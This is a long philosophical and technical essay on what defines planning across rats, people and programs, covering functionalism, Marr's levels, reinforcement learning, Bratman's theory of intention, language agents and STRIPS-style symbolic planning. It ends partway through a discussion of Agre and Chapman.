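# What makes a process planning, whatever it is built from

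## What is being asked when we ask whether a system plans?

Planning is working out what to do before doing it. People plan journeys and meals. Psychologists ascribe planning to rats that take a new route through a familiar maze, and engineers write programs that plan chess moves and delivery rounds. More recently, researchers have reported signs of planning in neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units whose connections change during training. These systems have almost no parts in common. A rat has neurons, a chess program has a list of positions and a rule for scoring them, and a neural network has layers of numbers. If "planning" means the same thing in every case, it must refer to something other than the parts a system is made of.

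In machine learning, *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) examined whether a program needs dedicated planning machinery or whether a general-purpose neural network can learn the necessary computations by trial and error. Its results favoured the general-purpose network, but assessing them requires a definition of planning. If planning means running one of the standard planning programs, a general-purpose network fails by definition. Defining it as choosing well would make the result trivial, because every skilled system would then count as planning.

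### Roles and the things that fill them

A sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch are all clocks, though they share no material or mechanism. The first uses a moving shadow, the second a swinging weight, and the third a vibrating crystal. Each is a clock because something in it changes regularly as time passes and people can tell the hour from that change. This describes a functional role, which is what a state or process does in a system (what causes it and what it causes) rather than what it is made of.

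In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that roles of this sort define mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with the mousetrap, which can be made of almost any material as long as it catches or kills mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a deliberately simplified account of pain, as a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and wincing. On this theory, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whether the state consists of activity in nerve fibres or in silicon. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation when physically different things fill the same role. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the biological example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans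 and on a very different structure, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

The philosopher David Lewis gave such definitions their standard logical form in 1972. For pain, the definition is roughly that there are some states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z*, *w* and wincing. It contains no mental words, names no organ, and defines the states together by their relations to one another. A definition of planning could take the same form, with roles such as aim, options, prediction, evaluation and guidance of action in place of the letters. An internal number would then count as an evaluation only because of what produces it and what it influences. The roles could come from the ordinary meaning of "planning" or from a scientific theory of behaviour, and the two might not agree about every case.

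Multiple realisation has critics, and their objections also apply to planning. In one famous experiment, scientists redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still, in some sense, see. Two kinds of tissue seemed to perform the same function. Sceptics replied, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports, that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. It is therefore unclear whether the function was the same, and whether the tissue was different in the way that matters. Anyone who claims that a brain and a neural network both plan has to answer the same two doubts.

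Lewis had a different reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out. Pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, with each identity holding only within its own domain. Later philosophers compared this to temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but must be something else in a vacuum, which has no molecules. One could likewise give separate physical accounts of planning in rats and in programs. This is coherent, but it leaves open why both are accounts of planning. A functional definition is meant to answer that question. Accepting one for planning doesn't commit anyone to functionalism about pain. Ordinary kinds such as mousetraps and valve lifters are functional too, as Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1972.

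### What is computed, how, and in what

"What does it do?" is still an ambiguous question. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can describe a device that processes information. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) explain these levels in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. The computational level covers "what the device does and why". The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device encodes information and the procedure it follows. The implementation level covers the physical parts and their operations.

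The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition, which the theory of addition describes. At the algorithmic level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when the sum exceeds nine. The choice of Arabic, Roman or binary numerals also belongs to this level. At the implementation level, the register is wires and transistors.

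The computational level covers why a device computes what it does, as well as what it computes, and the "why" is easy to overlook. Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate it with a brainstem circuit that helps move the eyes. The circuit receives signals for the eye's velocity and integrates them, in effect adding up velocity over time, to produce signals for its position. Integration is the right operation because the eye's real position depends on its real velocity in the same way. A full account of what a device computes therefore refers to the world in which it works.

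A definition of planning could sit at any of these levels:

- At the implementation level it would name a material or a part, such as a region of the brain, and would exclude everything built differently.
- At the computational level it would describe a result: the system produces the action that leads to the best outcome, in a world where the payoff of one choice depends on later ones. This ignores materials, but it may also admit a system that has merely memorised the right answers.
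- At the algorithmic level it would describe a procedure. If it named one procedure in full detail, it would exclude systems that reach their decisions by a related but different route.

There is room between the last two. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that scientists often look for design principles, patterns of organisation that produce the same result in mechanisms with different parts. In their example from gene regulation, two components inhibit each other. Over a wide range of conditions, this arrangement works as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has fallen much lower. A diagram of it labels the components only as X and Y, without specifying which molecules they are. A definition of planning by functional roles is best understood as a proposal of this kind, since it requires more than a correct output but does not require a particular program.

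### A plan, planning and carrying out a plan

A plan is a representation of possible future actions that can guide what a system does. Planning is the process that produces or revises a plan, and carrying out a plan is acting under its guidance. The three don't always occur together. A printed itinerary in a drawer is a plan, but it does no planning. A tourist who follows the itinerary carries out a plan that somebody else made. A couple who work out the details of a holiday and then stay at home have planned without carrying out their plan.

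The same distinction matters for machines. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. This definition alone is very weak, since anything that will go on acting has a sequence of future actions. The stronger requirement is that the network represent the plan causally, meaning that a simple model can predict the coming actions from the network's present internal state, and that changing that state changes the actions to match. The study defines search separately, as representing competing plans and selecting among them. A network could therefore contain a plan, in this sense, without having compared it with any other. Accounts of planning differ on whether a process that never compares plans counts as planning.

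### Policies and world models

Much of the research on planning borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In this vocabulary, a policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the usual technical definition, a function that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Every controller has a policy in this sense, including those that plan, so we can't tell whether a system plans by finding that it has one.

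A world model is anything in a system that can be used to predict what would follow from an action. It may be as simple as the knowledge that a left turn at a certain junction leads to Cedar Street, or it may include probabilities, such as a 40% chance that action 1 in state 3 leads to state 4. A model-based system chooses actions by using a world model to predict their consequences. A model-free system chooses them using values or habits stored from past experience, where an action's value is an estimate of the total future reward that follows from it.

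*Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* applies both ideas to people finding their way through mazes on a ten-by-ten grid by touch, with or without sight. Its model-based algorithm estimates which steps are open or blocked and uses those estimates to compute the value of each move. Its model-free algorithm relies on stored values and does not learn where steps lead.

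"Model-free" has a second use that causes much confusion. In the title *An investigation of model-free planning*, it means that the researchers trained their networks with a method that supplies no world model. It doesn't specify what the networks do once trained. Such training could in principle produce a network that predicts consequences internally, so the phrase "model-free planning" is not simply a contradiction.

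Decision-time planning happens while a system is choosing its present action, as when a chess program considers its replies to the move just played. Background planning happens earlier and improves a policy or a set of stored values, which the system later consults quickly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers only decision-time planning and defines it loosely, requiring that the agent "somehow" predict and evaluate the consequences of its actions, with or without an explicit world model.

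### Three controllers and two rooms

Suppose a robot starts at point S. Going left leads to room A, which has two exits, worth 0 and 8 points. Going right leads to room B, whose exits are worth 5 and 4. The robot's task is to score as many points as possible, and three different controllers could run it.

The planner has a world model, which records where each turn leads and what each exit pays. At S it works out the best it could do in each room:

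- Room A: max(0, 8) = 8
- Room B: max(5, 4) = 5

It compares 8 with 5 and goes left.

The learner has no such record. It has run through the rooms many times and keeps one number for each action in each place. After every step it moves the number for that action part of the way, say half, towards the sum of the points just received and the best number stored for the place it has reached. Suppose all the numbers start at zero and the learner goes left and takes the 8-point exit every time. After one run the number for that exit is 4 and the number for going left is still 0. After two runs they are 6 and 2, and after three they are 7 and 4, as the value of the exit gradually spreads back to the earlier choice. After enough runs in both directions the learner has stored 8 for left and 5 for right, and it goes left because 8 is larger.

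The table is a list of instructions. Its entry for S reads "go left". It contains no points and no record of where going left leads.

All three controllers go left, so an observer who saw only this choice could not tell them apart. The 8-point exit then drops to 1 point, and all three controllers receive the new value while the robot is at S.

| Controller | What it keeps | Choice before | What the announcement does | Choice after |
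|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Where actions lead and what exits pay | Left (8 against 5) | Changes one payoff in the world model; the planner recomputes 1 against 5 | Right |
| Learner | A value for each action, from experience | Left (8 against 5) | Nothing, until new experience arrives | Left |
| Table | An instruction for each listed situation | Left | Nothing, unless the table lists this announcement | Left, or right if it has a suitable entry |

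The learner's inability to take in an announcement is only part of its problem. If an engineer changed its stored value for the exit to 1, it would still go left, because that change would not yet have affected its value for "left" at the starting point, which would still be 8. Without the engineer's help, it has to discover the change by walking. At the same learning rate, it goes left three more times. Its value for left stays at 8 after the first run, then drops to 6.25 after the second and 4.5 after the third. It turns right on the fourth run.

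The learner could plan if it also remembered that going left leads to room A. Once the engineer had corrected the exit, it could rehearse going left and lower the value of that step before the robot moved. This is background planning, which uses a world model to improve stored values. A single machine can therefore both learn and plan, depending on whether its experience comes from acting or from its world model.

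The table is harder to judge. If it had an entry for every possible announcement, it would make the same choices as the planner, which is why philosophers have argued over whether such a table would show that behaviour is a poor guide to planning. The two would be alike at Marr's computational level, but the planner derives its answer from the rewards at the exits, while the table only looks its answer up.

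### What a good definition should do

A definition of planning should include the clear cases, such as a person comparing two routes on a map, a chess program looking several moves ahead, and the planner in the two rooms. A definition that excludes these describes something other than planning.

An account of planning should also exclude an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat has a set temperature, which resembles an aim, and it switches the heating on and off, but it responds only to the present reading. Nothing in it represents what the room would be like an hour from now if the heating stayed off. If this counted as planning, so would almost any regulated process, and the word would no longer distinguish the planner at S from the table.

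A definition of planning should not name particular parts, such as a cortex, a search tree or a module labelled "planner". This is hard to reconcile with the need to exclude systems that don't plan, such as a thermostat. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* argues that functional definitions of mental states suffer from "liberalism", meaning that they include things without minds, and that the obvious repairs exclude creatures because they are built differently. Adding conditions to keep the thermostat out of a definition of planning runs the same risk. A good definition should be able to include a heating controller that predicts tomorrow's temperatures under several schedules and picks the cheapest one that keeps the house warm, even if it comes in the same plastic case as the thermostat.

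## What do plans do in ordinary explanations of human action?

People explain one another's actions by what they believe, want, intend and plan, an everyday scheme that philosophers call folk psychology. If a woman leaves work early, a colleague may say that she plans to catch the six o'clock train and expects heavy traffic. The colleague knows nothing about her brain but can predict that she will turn down a drink at half past five. In folk psychology, therefore, people already identify plans by what the plans do.

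The verb "plan" has two uses. "She planned the trip" means that she worked out something about how to do it. "She plans to go" means that she has made up her mind, whether or not she has worked anything out. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied the second use, grouping "plan" with "intend" and "decide" and comparing these intention verbs with the desire verbs "want", "wish" and "hope". In sentences from a news database, the intention verbs were about the subject's own actions in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for the desire verbs. For example, a fan can want an athlete to win, but can plan only what the fan will do.

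Malle and Knobe also gave students sentences with the verb missing. When a sentence presented a large donation to charity as the conclusion of a man's reasoning, 97% of the students chose an intention verb. With the added detail that he still knew little about charities, 43% did. People evidently treat a plan to act as a result of reasoning that is closer to action than a wish is. The experiments show how English speakers classify states of mind, but Malle and Knobe leave open what those states are.

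### Bratman's theory and a flight home

Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), is the most developed account of the everyday notion of a plan. Earlier philosophers had often tried to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. On their view, when a man raises his arm to stop a cab, his intention consists only of wanting the cab and believing that raising his arm will bring it. Bratman began with intentions for the future and examined what they do in a person's life. He concluded that they usually belong to larger plans, which have several roles of their own.

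An example from Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) shows all of these roles. Bratman is staying at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

Before he adopts this plan, his wish to be home may compete with a wish to stay longer. Adopting it settles the question, so he normally stops weighing the two wishes, even if they were equally strong. People often settle on one of several equally attractive options, as Bratman noted in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), and that option then guides their later conduct although they never liked it better.

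The plan also resists reconsideration. If Bratman learns that he cannot fly on Sunday, he has to think again, because he cannot rationally intend what he believes to be impossible. One more reason to be home by Monday gives him nothing to rethink. A harder case is one in which he hears of a Monday flight that he would have slightly preferred. On Bratman's view, it can be reasonable to keep to Sunday even though he would switch if he reconsidered, since reconsidering takes time and may upset everything he has arranged around the flight. People seldom calculate whether to reconsider and instead rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no reason to act once the view behind it proves wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the value of stability.

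Once Bratman has settled on a flight, he has to find a way to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider taking it. A cab and a bus are both compatible with his plans, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He still chooses between them based on his desires and beliefs, but his earlier plans have given him the problem and ruled out one of the solutions. If he settles on a cab at 6 p.m., then at 6 p.m. he will normally try to take one.

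A man who decides to fly on Sunday does not need to know yet when he will leave the hotel or where his wife will meet him. He can fill in these details later. Most human plans are partial in this way, and people begin to act on them before they are complete.

### Consistency, coherence and limited minds

Two norms govern this filling in. Consistency requires that a person could carry out all their plans together if their beliefs were true. Means-end coherence requires them to fill in each plan with as much detail as they believe it needs by now. A traveller who plans to go to the airport on Sunday doesn't need to know on Friday how they will get there, but their plan is incoherent if they still don't know by late Sunday afternoon.

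Whether a person's plans are consistent depends on how much detail she has filled in. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book later. The two plans are compatible because she could pay for the book by card, but they conflict once she also intends to pay in cash.

Bratman gives two reasons why people need plans. Deliberation takes time, so a person who has thought about Sunday in advance doesn't have to do all the thinking that day. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. The wife can drive to the airport only if she can count on the flight. Bratman and colleagues add that the world changes while an agent thinks, which may undermine the assumptions behind its thinking.

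These reasons suggest that some of the roles belong to planning by limited creatures, not to planning in general. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task would not need to screen out options before deliberating, because it could compare them all afresh at each moment. The agent would still have to be predictable to those who rely on it, but it would not need plans to keep it from deliberating too much. A definition of planning that required resistance to reconsideration would therefore exclude a chess program that recalculates from scratch after every move.

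Other philosophers deny that Bratman has found a separate kind of mental state. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) argues that a human intention is a desire in the right setting. The traveller wants to be home, believes that boarding the plane when the time comes will make this more likely, and would start to board then without further reasoning. Sinhababu attributes the effects Bratman describes to familiar powers of desire, such as directing attention, and denies that every intention has all of these effects. But he grants that engineers could build artificial intelligences with intentions of Bratman's kind, which do not consist of beliefs and desires. Much of this dispute is therefore about what plays the role of intention in humans. As Cariani observes, it matters little to someone designing an artificial agent, who can give intentions a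 distinct role whatever they are made of.

### Plans in software

In 1988 Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the theory into an outline for a program, later known as IRMA. The outline became a model for belief-desire-intention (BDI) software, in which a program keeps separate records of the information it treats as true, its goals, and the actions it has committed to.

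The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete each unfinished plan, and the opportunity analyser proposes options when the surroundings change. A filter discards any option that conflicts with existing plans. The deliberation process weighs the remaining options and adds its choice to the plans, which shape the next round. An override can keep an option that the filter would discard, which reopens the earlier decision.

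The override is difficult to design, as Bratman and colleagues show with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is clearly worthwhile, because turning a knob costs far less than a new tube. In another case, Rosie discovers that the old tube is repairable, compares repair with replacement at length, and finds repair slightly better. The improvement is not worth the time spent on the comparison. Making Rosie less likely to reconsider would avoid such waste, but Rosie would then miss some real opportunities. The override also has to take less effort than full deliberation, or it saves nothing. Cariani proposes that an agent should check a conflicting option in some single respect that takes almost no effort to assess, and reconsider if the option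 is valuable enough in that respect.

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) stated mathematical conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, and used them to analyse three roles that Bratman had given to intentions.

All of this concerns plans that an agent already has or is filling in. Bratman and colleagues use the word "plan" only for what an agent has adopted, and store the agent's recipes in a separate plan library. A recipe records which actions would achieve which effects under which conditions. Knowing how to take the bus to the airport is a recipe, while intending to take it on Sunday is part of a plan. Their 1988 outline doesn't specify how the means-end reasoner should find new means, which they considered a problem shared by many other designs.

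Working out new sequences of actions takes a lot of computation, so most BDI programming languages avoided it. Programmers wrote the recipes in advance, and the running program chose among them. Such a program can commit to a goal, select a recipe that suits the situation and fill in its steps as it goes. It can even produce a sequence that nobody wrote out in full, because a step in one recipe may be a smaller goal that several other recipes could meet. But if no recipe fits, it cannot create one. Of the five roles, the program has an aim, options and guidance of action, but the programmer did most of the prediction by working out in advance that these steps would achieve that goal. Later designers also saw this gap and added planners that build new recipes from descriptions of individual actions.

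### Pollock puts the making of plans first

In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock, who designed an agent architecture called OSCAR, holds that a rational agent is essentially one that can make plans and carry them out. In his view, such an agent gathers knowledge mainly so that it can do this.

Pollock thought that AI researchers had too quickly equated planning with a search for a sequence of actions guaranteed to succeed. People almost never have such a guarantee. To feed his cat, Pollock opens a can, empties it into a bowl and puts the bowl in front of the cat. This plan will fail if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or is frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of such conditions is endless. He also can't list every effect in advance. He normally ignores the little weight the cat gains from a meal, but it matters if the cat is balancing on a board that is about to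 give way.

In STRIPS, the standard notation for planning programs, a person lists beforehand what each action requires and what it changes. Pollock objected that this person must already know which facts will matter to the problem, and so has done much of the planning. A human planner discovers which facts matter while planning, because each stage of the plan raises factual questions and the answers change the plan. Planning therefore has to alternate with reasoning about the world.

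Like Bratman, Pollock held that good plans leave details open. Someone can plan to fly to Los Angeles before looking up any flights. Pollock also gave a rule for choosing between plans, which compares what each can be expected to achieve with what it is likely to cost:

expected value = (value of the goal × probability of success) − expected cost

Suppose catching the flight home is worth 100 points to a traveller. A cab costs 40 points and has a 95% chance of getting him there in time, which gives 95 − 40 = 55. A bus costs 5 points and has an 85% chance, which gives 85 − 5 = 80, so the bus is better. If he leaves half an hour later, the chance for the bus may fall to 50% and its value to 45, while the cab stays at 55 and becomes the better choice. This is why Pollock insisted that an agent should evaluate a plan with its timetable included, rather than add the timetable afterwards.

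Pollock and Bratman agree about much of what a finished plan looks like. Pollock requires more of the process that produces the plan, which must predict and evaluate under uncertainty. Bratman explains more fully why an agent should stop evaluating once it has a plan.

### Is planning just simulation?

In *Plans, Planning, and Intentions*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, David Barack and Daniel Burnston dispute the order of events in Bratman's theory. They attribute two claims to him, that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it switches a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. They reject both based on reinforcement learning, and propose that planning is simulating the outcomes of future decisions using a model of the environment.

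Barack and Burnston's evidence comes from tasks with several stages, in which the first choice makes some later options more or less likely. An agent who simulates will make the first choice by considering how often it has been rewarded, how likely it is to lead to each set of later options, and what those options are worth. If an experimenter changes the probabilities or the later rewards, the first choice should change too. They report that researchers often observe this pattern in complex choice tasks.

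From this they argue that simulating outcomes is a way of deliberating, so an intention can at best arise together with planning. They also argue that an agent works out the value of an end by running through the steps that lead to it. Those steps are the means, so the agent selects means and ends together. This holds at every level of detail, from choosing to have a drink to choosing the angle of the arm that reaches for it.

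The trip home supports part of this. A sensible traveller who knew that no transport ran to the airport on Sunday evening would not choose that flight. Thinking about means can shape the choice of an end, and any theory that kept the two strictly apart would be wrong about people. Bratman and his colleagues make the weaker claim that people frequently decide on an end and leave questions about means for later. The traveller can check that there is some way to the airport, decide to fly, and wait until Sunday to choose between the cab and the bus.

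Bratman can also reply more generally that his theory describes what a plan does once someone has adopted it, not how they found it. The design of IRMA supports this reading. Cariani points out that it is neutral about what happens inside deliberation, though he himself assumes some calculation of expected value. A programmer could use Barack and Burnston's simulator for deliberation without changing the filter or the override. The simulator would produce the decision to fly on Sunday, which would end deliberation about Sunday and limit the options the simulator evaluates next, in deliberation about transport.

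The reply leaves one real disagreement, because Barack and Burnston offer their thesis as an account of what planning is. By their definition, a traveller who simulates and compares every route home but never settles on one has planned. By Bratman's account he still has no plan, because nothing yet guides his conduct or limits his further thinking. The tourist who follows somebody else's itinerary has a plan in Bratman's sense, and she goes on planning when she fits a dinner around it, but she has not simulated the journey. The accounts disagree about these travellers because Barack and Burnston treat prediction as essential, while Bratman treats guiding action as essential.

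A task with a few quick choices leaves an earlier decision little time to have any effect. To distinguish a pure simulator more sharply from someone with a plan of Bratman's kind, researchers could let people settle on a long course of action and then slightly improve an option they had rejected. A pure simulator that reruns its comparison will switch as soon as the rejected option comes out ahead, while someone with such a plan will often not reconsider.

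### Language agents with written plans

If plans are whatever fills the right role, a computer file might be one. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a similar argument about language agents, which are programs built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The surrounding program keeps files in ordinary English that record what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. They argue that the sentences in these files get their functional roles from the program, which specifies how the language model must use them to determine what the agent does.

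Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written life story and adds its observations to a record. A language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a detailed plan for the day, which the resident can revise if something unexpected happens. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited all the others, asked them what activities they would like and used their answers in its preparations. An observer would find it hard to explain all these conversations without mentioning the party.

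Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue mainly for beliefs and desires, and they test several theories. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that such states must have a meaning that can fit or fail to fit the world, have causes and effects, and largely obey the generalisations of folk psychology. The stored sentences meet all three conditions. They also satisfy a definition in Lewis's form when folk psychology supplies the roles, because engineers designed the files to work as folk psychology expects. The same reasoning applies to the written plans.

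Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge an objection from psychofunctionalism, the view that the roles that define mental states come from the scientific study of human cognition, not from common sense. Language agents differ so much internally from humans that a psychofunctionalist may deny that they have beliefs or desires, and could deny that they have plans for the same reason. The usual reply, which goes back to Block, is that this standard is chauvinistic towards minds unlike ours. That reply is strong if the aim is to define planning for rats and programs as well as people, but it doesn't show that a given file has the role its name suggests.

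Whether the text is a plan depends on how it affects the agent's behaviour. In IRMA, a filter removes options that conflict with a plan. In a language agent of the Smallville type, the plan is more text for the language model to read, which it may follow, ignore or contradict the next moment. An experimenter could replace "hold the party at five" with "hold the party at seven" and see whether the agent now invites people for seven and turns down other engagements at that hour. If it does, the sentence guides action and rules out conflicting options, as Bratman's plans do. If the agent behaves as before, the text isn't working as a plan, even if the file is called one.

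## How does symbolic AI define planning, and how much of that definition needs symbols or search?

In symbolic AI, programmers describe the world to a computer in explicit statements, such as "the robot is in the hall", and write rules for changing those statements. Symbolic AI planning began in the late 1950s with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS), which *Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) calls the first AI planner.

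GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a smaller goal, which the program treated the same way.

Suppose a robot is in a hall and its goal is to be in the study. The study door is locked and the key is on the hall floor. A planning program starts with the difference between the current state and the goal, which is that the robot is in the wrong room. Going through the door would remove this difference, but the door must first be unlocked, and that requires the key. The program has now worked back from the goal to an action the robot can take immediately, which is picking up the key.

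Means-end analysis is a way of finding plans, but it doesn't define what makes a sequence of actions a correct plan. The usual definition comes from a later program.

### A STRIPS problem and its solution

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed STRIPS around 1970 for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit statements of everything an action leaves unchanged, for example that a box stays where it is when the robot drives off. This difficulty is part of the frame problem. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) avoided it by listing only what each action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same.

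In the simplified form that Geffner gives, a STRIPS problem has four parts, *P* = ⟨*F*, *O*, *I*, *G*⟩. *F* is a set of facts that can each be true or false. *O* is a set of actions. *I* contains the facts that are true at the start, and *G* contains the facts that must be true at the end. Each action *a* has three lists of facts: those it needs (Pre(*a*)), those it makes true (Add(*a*)), and those it makes false (Del(*a*)).

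A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action is possible in *s* if *s* contains everything in Pre(*a*), and it leads to the state

*f*(*a*, *s*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

In words, start with *s*, take out the facts on the delete list and put in those on the add list. With a lamp thrown in, the robot's problem has seven facts and four actions:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
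|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | robot in hall, key on floor | key in hand | key on floor |
| Unlock the door | robot in hall, key in hand, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
| Enter the study | robot in hall, door unlocked | robot in study | robot in hall |
| Switch on the lamp | robot in hall | lamp on | nothing |

The starting state is {robot in hall, key on floor, door locked} and the goal is {robot in study}. The solution takes three steps:

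1. Taking the key is possible and gives {robot in hall, key in hand, door locked}.
2. Unlocking the door is now possible and gives {robot in hall, key in hand, door unlocked}.
3. Entering the study gives {robot in study, key in hand, door unlocked}, which contains the goal.

A solution is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state the earlier ones produce, and the final state contains every fact in *G*. A sequence that begins with unlocking the door is not a solution, because the robot doesn't have the key yet. Taking the key, switching on the lamp, unlocking the door and entering is a solution, though not the shortest.

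This definition doesn't mention search. It sets conditions on a sequence, but not on how the sequence is produced. A lucky guess would be as good a solution as the output of a planning program, and anyone could check it by working down the table. Researchers call this kind of problem classical planning. It defines a correct plan exactly, but lets "planning" mean any process that produces one.

### Forward, backward and by logic

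Forward search starts from the initial state and tries every possible action, which here means taking the key or switching on the lamp. The program then tries every action from each resulting state, and keeps going until it finds a state in which the robot is in the study. By the third round it may have generated six new states, three of which differ from other states only in that the lamp is on.

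Backward search starts from the goal. Only entering adds "robot in study", so the program replaces the goal with what entering needs, the robot in the hall and the door unlocked. Only unlocking adds "door unlocked", and it needs the key. Only taking the key adds "key in hand", and everything this requires is true at the start. The lamp never comes up, because no action needs it.

Translation into logic looks quite different. The program fixes a number of steps and writes a long formula that is true only if a solution of that length exists. Every action and fact gets a time stamp, and one small part of the formula is

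not (enter at step 3) or (door unlocked after step 2)

which rules out walking through a locked door. Other parts encode the start, the goal and the rule that facts change only when an action changes them. A general-purpose program called a SAT solver then looks for a way of marking each stamped statement true or false that makes the whole formula true. With one or two steps no such marking exists. With three steps one does, and the actions marked true are the plan. Programmers use the same solvers on problems that have nothing to do with acting.

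All of these methods can return the same three steps, so none of them is essential to having a plan. Search is so prominent because realistic problems are large. Each new fact doubles the number of combinations, and Geffner calculates that a program generating ten million states a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to go through every combination of 100 facts.

Modern planners handle this by estimating how far each state is from the goal. They often do this by ignoring the delete lists, so that nothing stops being true and a robot can be in two rooms at once. The altered problem is much easier to solve, and the planner uses the length of that solution as the estimate. In the hall the estimate is 3. Switching on the lamp leaves it at 3, while taking the key lowers it to 2. A program that always moves to the state with the lowest estimate goes straight to the study.

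Geffner works through a small block-stacking problem in this way and says that it needs no search. That is true in the sense that the program never explores a path it later abandons, but it still compares the results of the available actions before taking one. The altered problem can make even this comparison unnecessary, because its solution also indicates which actions are worth considering. In the hall, the only such action is taking the key. In larger problems the estimates are often misleading, and the program has to try several paths.

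### What is left without symbols

The symbols are as replaceable as the search. Before introducing STRIPS, Geffner defines the same kind of problem using a set of states, a starting state, some goal states, the actions available in each state, their costs and a function that gives the result of each action. This definition contains no facts and no logic. STRIPS is a compact way of writing such a problem down, because seven facts take less space than a list of their 128 combinations. STRIPS also makes it easy to remove the delete lists. A program written only for stacking blocks could store each tower as a list and solve the same problems.

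Geffner's own definition of planning is broader still. He describes three ways a system can choose its next action. A designer or evolution can build the response in, the system can learn it from experience, or the system can compute it from a model of the situation, the actions and the goals. Planning is the third way. The table, the learner and the planner in the two rooms are examples of the three, in that order. On this view, a system that learns its model and then uses it to choose actions also plans.

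Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, informally describe planning as choosing and organising actions for some purpose, which requires predicting the actions' effects. They call any collection of actions with a simple structure a plan, whether it is a sequence, a partly ordered set or a policy. At the port of Bremen, the overall plan for each car is to unload it, unpack it, store it, wait for an order, treat it and deliver it. A person can write this plan down once and for all. By their definition, planning is producing or repairing plans, for instance when the chosen storage area turns out to be unavailable.

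The two accounts agree about aims and prediction but can differ on a simple choice. If a machine predicts what each of two buttons will do and presses the better one, it plans by Geffner's definition, because it has used a model to select an action. Ghallab and colleagues' phrase fits this case poorly, because the machine has hardly organised anything. The accounts differ on whether the options must be courses of action or can be single acts.

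A STRIPS problem supplies four of the five roles: an aim in *G*, options in *O*, prediction in the add and delete lists, and a simple form of evaluation in the goal test and the costs. It doesn't supply guidance of action, because a solution still counts as one if nobody carries it out. Ghallab and colleagues make a similar complaint about their own field, which they say has produced many planners but very few systems that act.

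### Programs to execute or resources for acting

In the 1980s several researchers attacked classical planning's account of how plans guide action. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, called it the plan-as-program view, in which a clever planner writes out the steps and a simple executive carries them out mechanically, returning to the planner if something goes wrong.

They had four objections to such plans. Finding one takes an impractical amount of computation. Unpredictable events, such as other people's actions, disrupt the plans. The plans have to be extremely detailed, because a simple executive can't fill in anything left out. And someone has to connect the words of the plan to the things in front of the robot. The robot can't follow an instruction to put block A on block B until it can tell which block is A, and identifying the right object can be hard when the objects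 are luggage in an airport.

For their alternative, plan-as-communication, they gave three people directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions named Essex Street, though no sign near the crossing showed that name, and left out a short detour around a fence. The directions also included taking the first right, with no warning that the entrance to a parking lot didn't count. All three walkers had no difficulty. They used the directions as one resource, along with what they could see and what they already knew about streets.

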